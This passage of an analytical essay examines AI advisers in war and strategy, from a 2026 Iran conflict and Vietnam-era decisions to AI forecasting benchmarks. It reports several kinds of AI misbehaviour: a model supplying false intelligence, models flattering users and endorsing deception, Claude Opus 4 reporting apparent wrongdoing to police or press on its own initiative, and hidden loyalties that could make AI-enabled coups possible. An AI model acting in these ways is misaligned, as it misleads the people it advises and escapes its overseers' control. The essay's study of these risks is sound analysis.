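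Another error came closer to affecting strategy. Walker's (2026) *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* reports that a human analyst based an intelligence report on false claims from an AI model. Wattan's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, says that the United States wrongly believed a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Officials discovered the mistake only after moving forces to make the ship submit to an inspection. The story comes from a CNN report in September, and one of CNN's sources claimed that the incident almost started a war, so the danger may be exaggerated. Governments have also acted on false reports without AI, as Johnson did over a reported second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin.

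### Counting targets

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said in March that AI tools were helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In July, Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that American forces had mostly exhausted the list of designated targets in Iran, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. O'Connor compares this with remarks by Curtis LeMay during the Korean War.

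In June, Turse (2026) found in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. In late November, almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Khamenei's son had replaced him. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections.

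Like the body count in Vietnam, the number of targets struck was a proxy for progress toward winning. It was probably more accurate, since a satellite can photograph a destroyed building more easily than an officer can count the dead in a jungle. But inaccuracy was only part of the problem with the body count. Iran kept fighting after the list of targets ran out, as the enemy in Vietnam had after its losses passed Westmoreland's crossover point.

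Software also makes it easier to lengthen the target list. The Joint Chiefs wanted to hit 94 targets in North Vietnam in 1965, and the first day of the Iran war covered more than ten times as many. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one target may be a whole port and another a single launcher. Still, when a system can always suggest another target, a high count mainly shows how fast the system works. This does not mean that officers inflated the figures or that their promotions depended on them, as happened with the body count in Vietnam.

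Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on protecting civilians, worries more about what happens after a strike. He told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, he said, and an AI that copies existing procedures will repeat them faster. The Air Force had the same problem when it bombed hamlets with low grades in Vietnam.

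### Who misjudged the war

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when speed and scale did not bring victory.

The argument is mostly convincing. Killing Khamenei and striking 13,000 targets in a month was an extraordinary military achievement, and it would have counted as a success if destroying those targets had been enough to win. The argument is weakest on Minab, because a system that proposes targets faster than people can check them is not doing its whole job, even if every component works. Lewis points out that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so their AI tools do not have them. The militaries are therefore partly at fault.

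Gary Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* reports a foreign diplomat's opinion that the United States underestimated Iran's resilience, overestimated the chance of regime change and failed to foresee Iran's countermoves. The diplomat presumed the Americans had used AI to plan their strategy, and thought it had been good for operations but not for strategy. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues that this is because the models lack a robust understanding of the world, do badly in situations unlike their training data, and tend to tell users their ideas are wonderful.

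The third reason is the most relevant to a president who has already made up his mind, and Gouré's reception in Washington shows that human advisers can win favor the same way. But the diplomat was guessing about the use of AI, and people can make all three mistakes without it. One of Marcus's readers replied that just before the war they had asked DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, whether an American attack would replace Iran's government with one that Trump found tolerable. It put the odds at "basically zero". This is an anecdote about a single answer, and DeepSeek might have given a different one another time, since the benchmark found it the least consistent of the eight models on questions of escalation.

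## Would a superhuman adviser escape these limits?

Nobody has shown that the AI models of 2026 give better strategic advice than good human experts. But companies are improving their models quickly, so a government may one day have a superhuman strategist, an AI whose advice is reliably better than that of the best human experts. Such an adviser would probably remove some of the causes of failure seen in the Cold War, but not others.

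### What a better adviser could fix

The advisers on Vietnam missed some evidence in their own files. An AI that ran thousands of comparisons a day on the hamlet records might have found out in time that bombing low-graded hamlets was strengthening the Viet Cong.

In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's electoral board. A machine also has no career to protect, whereas a battalion commander in Vietnam could hurt his by reporting an honest body count.

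A superhuman adviser's habit of giving numbers might help as much as its speed. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. If an adviser gives probabilities, officials can check whether events it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, which is known as calibration. McGeorge Bundy's estimate that bombing North Vietnam had between a 25 and a 75 percent chance of working would have been hard to check this way because the range was so wide.

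Developers can also make a machine forecast the same event again. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, companies give their systems snapshots of old data, change the instructions, and see whether the forecasts improve. Human analysts can't repeat a forecast this way once they know the outcome. The method also fails if the outcome was in a model's training text, so nobody could fairly test a model's advice on whether to bomb North Vietnam if it was trained on the Pentagon Papers.

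### The forecasting record so far

Human experts set a lower standard for forecasting than their reputations suggest. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions offered three outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease, or no change. As a group, the experts did slightly worse than someone who always gave the three outcomes equal chances. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat most of the experts.

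Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran a forecasting project for an American intelligence research agency and found that a small minority of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, did much better than the rest. In a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, cited by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

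AI forecasters, which the forecasting platform Metaculus calls bots, usually combine one or more language models with software that searches the news. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of the best bots with a team of its top human forecasters, the Pros. Both teams forecast the same questions before anyone knows the answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the bots' average score in each season, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

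| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities the teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the correct answer a probability nearly a fifth lower than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the gap was too small to distinguish from luck. Individual Pros still had an edge, with four of the ten beating every bot that season, down from nine in the spring.

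On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours on it. All the questions settled within about four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that a cup has only about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part in the results.

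Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July from a separate test. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and updated their predictions little, which is not how they normally work. It also suspected that the AI systems were copying prices from prediction markets.

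Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, examined 527 forecasters on the same test and found none that demonstrably beat the market price it had been given. The 527 included the superforecasters, so the finding is as much a problem for Good Judgment as for the AI companies.

On questions that are settled within months, the best AI systems now seem about as accurate as very good human forecasters, and they are far cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one company's AI can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Governments have started to buy AI forecasting services, and the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

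### Forecasting what a decision would do

A president deciding whether to send troops wants to know what will happen if he does and what will happen if he doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought AI systems were behind the top superforecasters, though a better measurement was some months away.

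Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because leaders choose drastic actions when things are already going badly. In the invented example below, a war is going badly half the time, and sending troops lowers the risk of collapse whether or not it is going badly.

| The war is going | Chance that the president sends troops | Risk of collapse with troops | Risk of collapse without |
|---|---|---|---|
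| Badly | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Well | 20% | 5% | 10% |

When the president sends troops, the war is going badly in 80 percent of cases, so the average risk of collapse is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5, or 33 percent. When he does not, the war is going badly in 20 percent of cases, so the average risk is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10, or 18 percent. A forecaster asked "if he sends troops, will the government collapse?" would correctly put the risk at 33 percent, and a careless reader would conclude that troops cause collapse.

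The forecaster can correct for this by making separate forecasts for each situation. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 situations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. But the correction works only for factors the forecaster knows about. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to measure how well AI systems separate causes from coincidences. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which is impossible with a real war.

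### How many forecasts make a record

Suppose an official wants to know whether an adviser is right 80 percent of the time or only 70 percent. He wants at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a 70 percent adviser differs from that standard, and an 80 percent chance of recognizing an 80 percent adviser. The number of independent forecasts he needs is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 152

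The two square roots measure how much luck affects each adviser's record, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent that the official chose. With about 150 forecasts, he would accept the adviser as better than 70 percent if it got more than about 77 percent right. An adviser whose true accuracy is 80 percent would pass about four times in five. He would need nearly 300 forecasts from each adviser to compare two whose records are both uncertain.

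American presidents made perhaps ten major decisions about Vietnam in the 1960s. An adviser who is right 80 percent of the time would most likely get eight of ten right, but one who is right 70 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of doing at least that well. If an official began with no idea which of the two he had, eight right out of ten should raise his confidence that he had the better adviser only from 50 to 56 percent. Ten out of ten would raise it only to 79 percent, and the war would be over by the time he had those results.

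He could instead ask for many smaller forecasts, such as how many soldiers would come down from the North next month or whether a province would stay quiet. This is probably the best use of an AI adviser in a war, and it would have exposed some of the optimism of the 1960s within weeks. But forecasts about one war tend to be right or wrong together because they depend on the same few judgments about the enemy. If 150 forecasts fall into ten groups of 15, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide as much evidence as about 29 independent forecasts (150 / (1 + 14 × 0.3)). And an adviser who is good at forecasting next month's infiltration might still be wrong about whether Hanoi would ever give up.

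### Goals, opponents and false reports

A government can't learn what to want from forecasts. McNaughton wanted above all to avoid a humiliating defeat in South Vietnam. A superhuman adviser that accepted that aim might have recommended bombing even if it expected the bombing to fail. It could have warned Johnson how long the war would last, but Johnson got that warning from the commandant of the Marine Corps.

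An opponent's aims are often secret. AI can cope with some secrecy. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of players in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate privately and often betray each other. But every Diplomacy player has the same known aim, to control the most territory. In 1965 few people outside Hanoi could say how many lives Le Duan would sacrifice to unify Vietnam, and he may not have known himself. In some situations, greater intelligence also gains nothing. In the raiding game with two targets, a defender who randomizes correctly limits his average loss, however intelligent the attacker is.

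False reports are harder still to correct. If a hundred district advisers score the security of their areas, each with a random error of about 10 points and a bias of 15 points in the favorable direction, averaging their scores reduces the random error to about 1 point but leaves the 15-point bias. A very good analyst might detect exaggeration from other evidence, such as the small number of weapons captured in Operation Speedy Express. But once officers learned that a machine was checking weapons, some would start reporting more of them. The machine would then need information that the officers did not control, such as satellite pictures or interviews by someone else.

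### Persuasion, flattery and trust

A client may also reject good advice, and a more persuasive adviser might seem to solve this problem. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasiveness in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had out-persuaded them did not close the gap.

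In the last experiment, the AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had talked about something unrelated, and those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI's advantage in changing opinions to the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When they limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information. An official therefore can't treat being convinced as a sign that the advice is sound. A rule that memos must be short might give him some protection.

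The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, whereas a president has staff who can argue back. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a president would talk to his adviser every day, and it would know a great deal about him. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether fitting a message to someone's personality makes it much more persuasive.

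Flattery, by contrast, moves the adviser toward the client's views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun praising almost anything users proposed. The company said it had relied too much on users' immediate reactions in training. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in the study trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again.

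A machine has no career, but the company that trains it has customers, and training it on what they like can affect its advice much as pleasing the Air Force affected RAND's. Flattery is easier to detect in a machine. An official's staff can ask it the same question twice, once as someone who favors bombing and once as someone who opposes it. If the model's estimate of the chance of success changes from 60 to 35 percent, it is responding to the client's views. This test would not have worked on Gouré, because he would have noticed it.

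Officers may also rely on a machine without being persuaded by it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. That training suited an attack by many missiles better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much. Those who knew nothing about it were somewhat wary, and those who knew more were better balanced.

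Few of Horowitz and Kahn's subjects were officers, and officers may be more skeptical. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who surveyed students at American war colleges, reported in 2023 that they could approve of using AI-enabled weapons they did not trust. In a war, approving of weapons they distrust might be worse than overconfidence, because an officer who doubts the system but expects everyone to follow it has little reason to speak up.

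### Advisers who can refuse

Human advisers can argue, resign, or leak. In 1970 three members of Henry Kissinger's staff, Anthony Lake, Roger Morris and William Watts, resigned over the invasion of Cambodia, but the invasion went ahead. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers the next year, and the war lasted almost four more years. Advisers are a weak check on a president who has made up his mind. The people who carry out his orders are a stronger check because he can't act without them.

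Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, centers on the risk that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems loyal to one person did the work of soldiers, analysts and administrators, that person would no longer need anyone's consent. The paper also warns that developers might build in hidden loyalties, or that a small group might keep the most capable systems for itself. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discusses the argument in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

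One objection is that human loyalty has often helped tyrants. Generals carry out most coups, and an army of machines without ambitions of its own might be less likely to overthrow an elected government. That depends on who can change the machines' instructions, which Davidson and his coauthors would regulate. A ruler who gave his AI enough power to seize the country would also be taking a risk, since he could not easily stop it if it had aims of its own. That risk might deter a careful ruler, but it doesn't make anyone else safer.

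Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and outside experts to check the systems for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to share access to the most capable systems. Shared access would also matter for advice. If a congressional committee could question the same adviser directly, a president would find it harder to announce a more hopeful forecast than the one he had received.

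Refusal is harder to design. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model had sometimes reported apparent wrongdoing to the police or the press when testers gave it email access and told it to take initiative. This alarmed many users. Their concern had some basis, because a model that misreads a secret plan could expose it during a crisis.

A model that refused only unlawful orders would avoid this problem, but it would probably have helped Johnson in July 1965. Most officials thought he had the power to send the troops, and he was free to announce fewer than he had approved. No government is likely to buy an adviser that might leak its secrets as Ellsberg did. The more practical safeguard is to keep a full record of the machine's advice and let some people outside the president's control read it.
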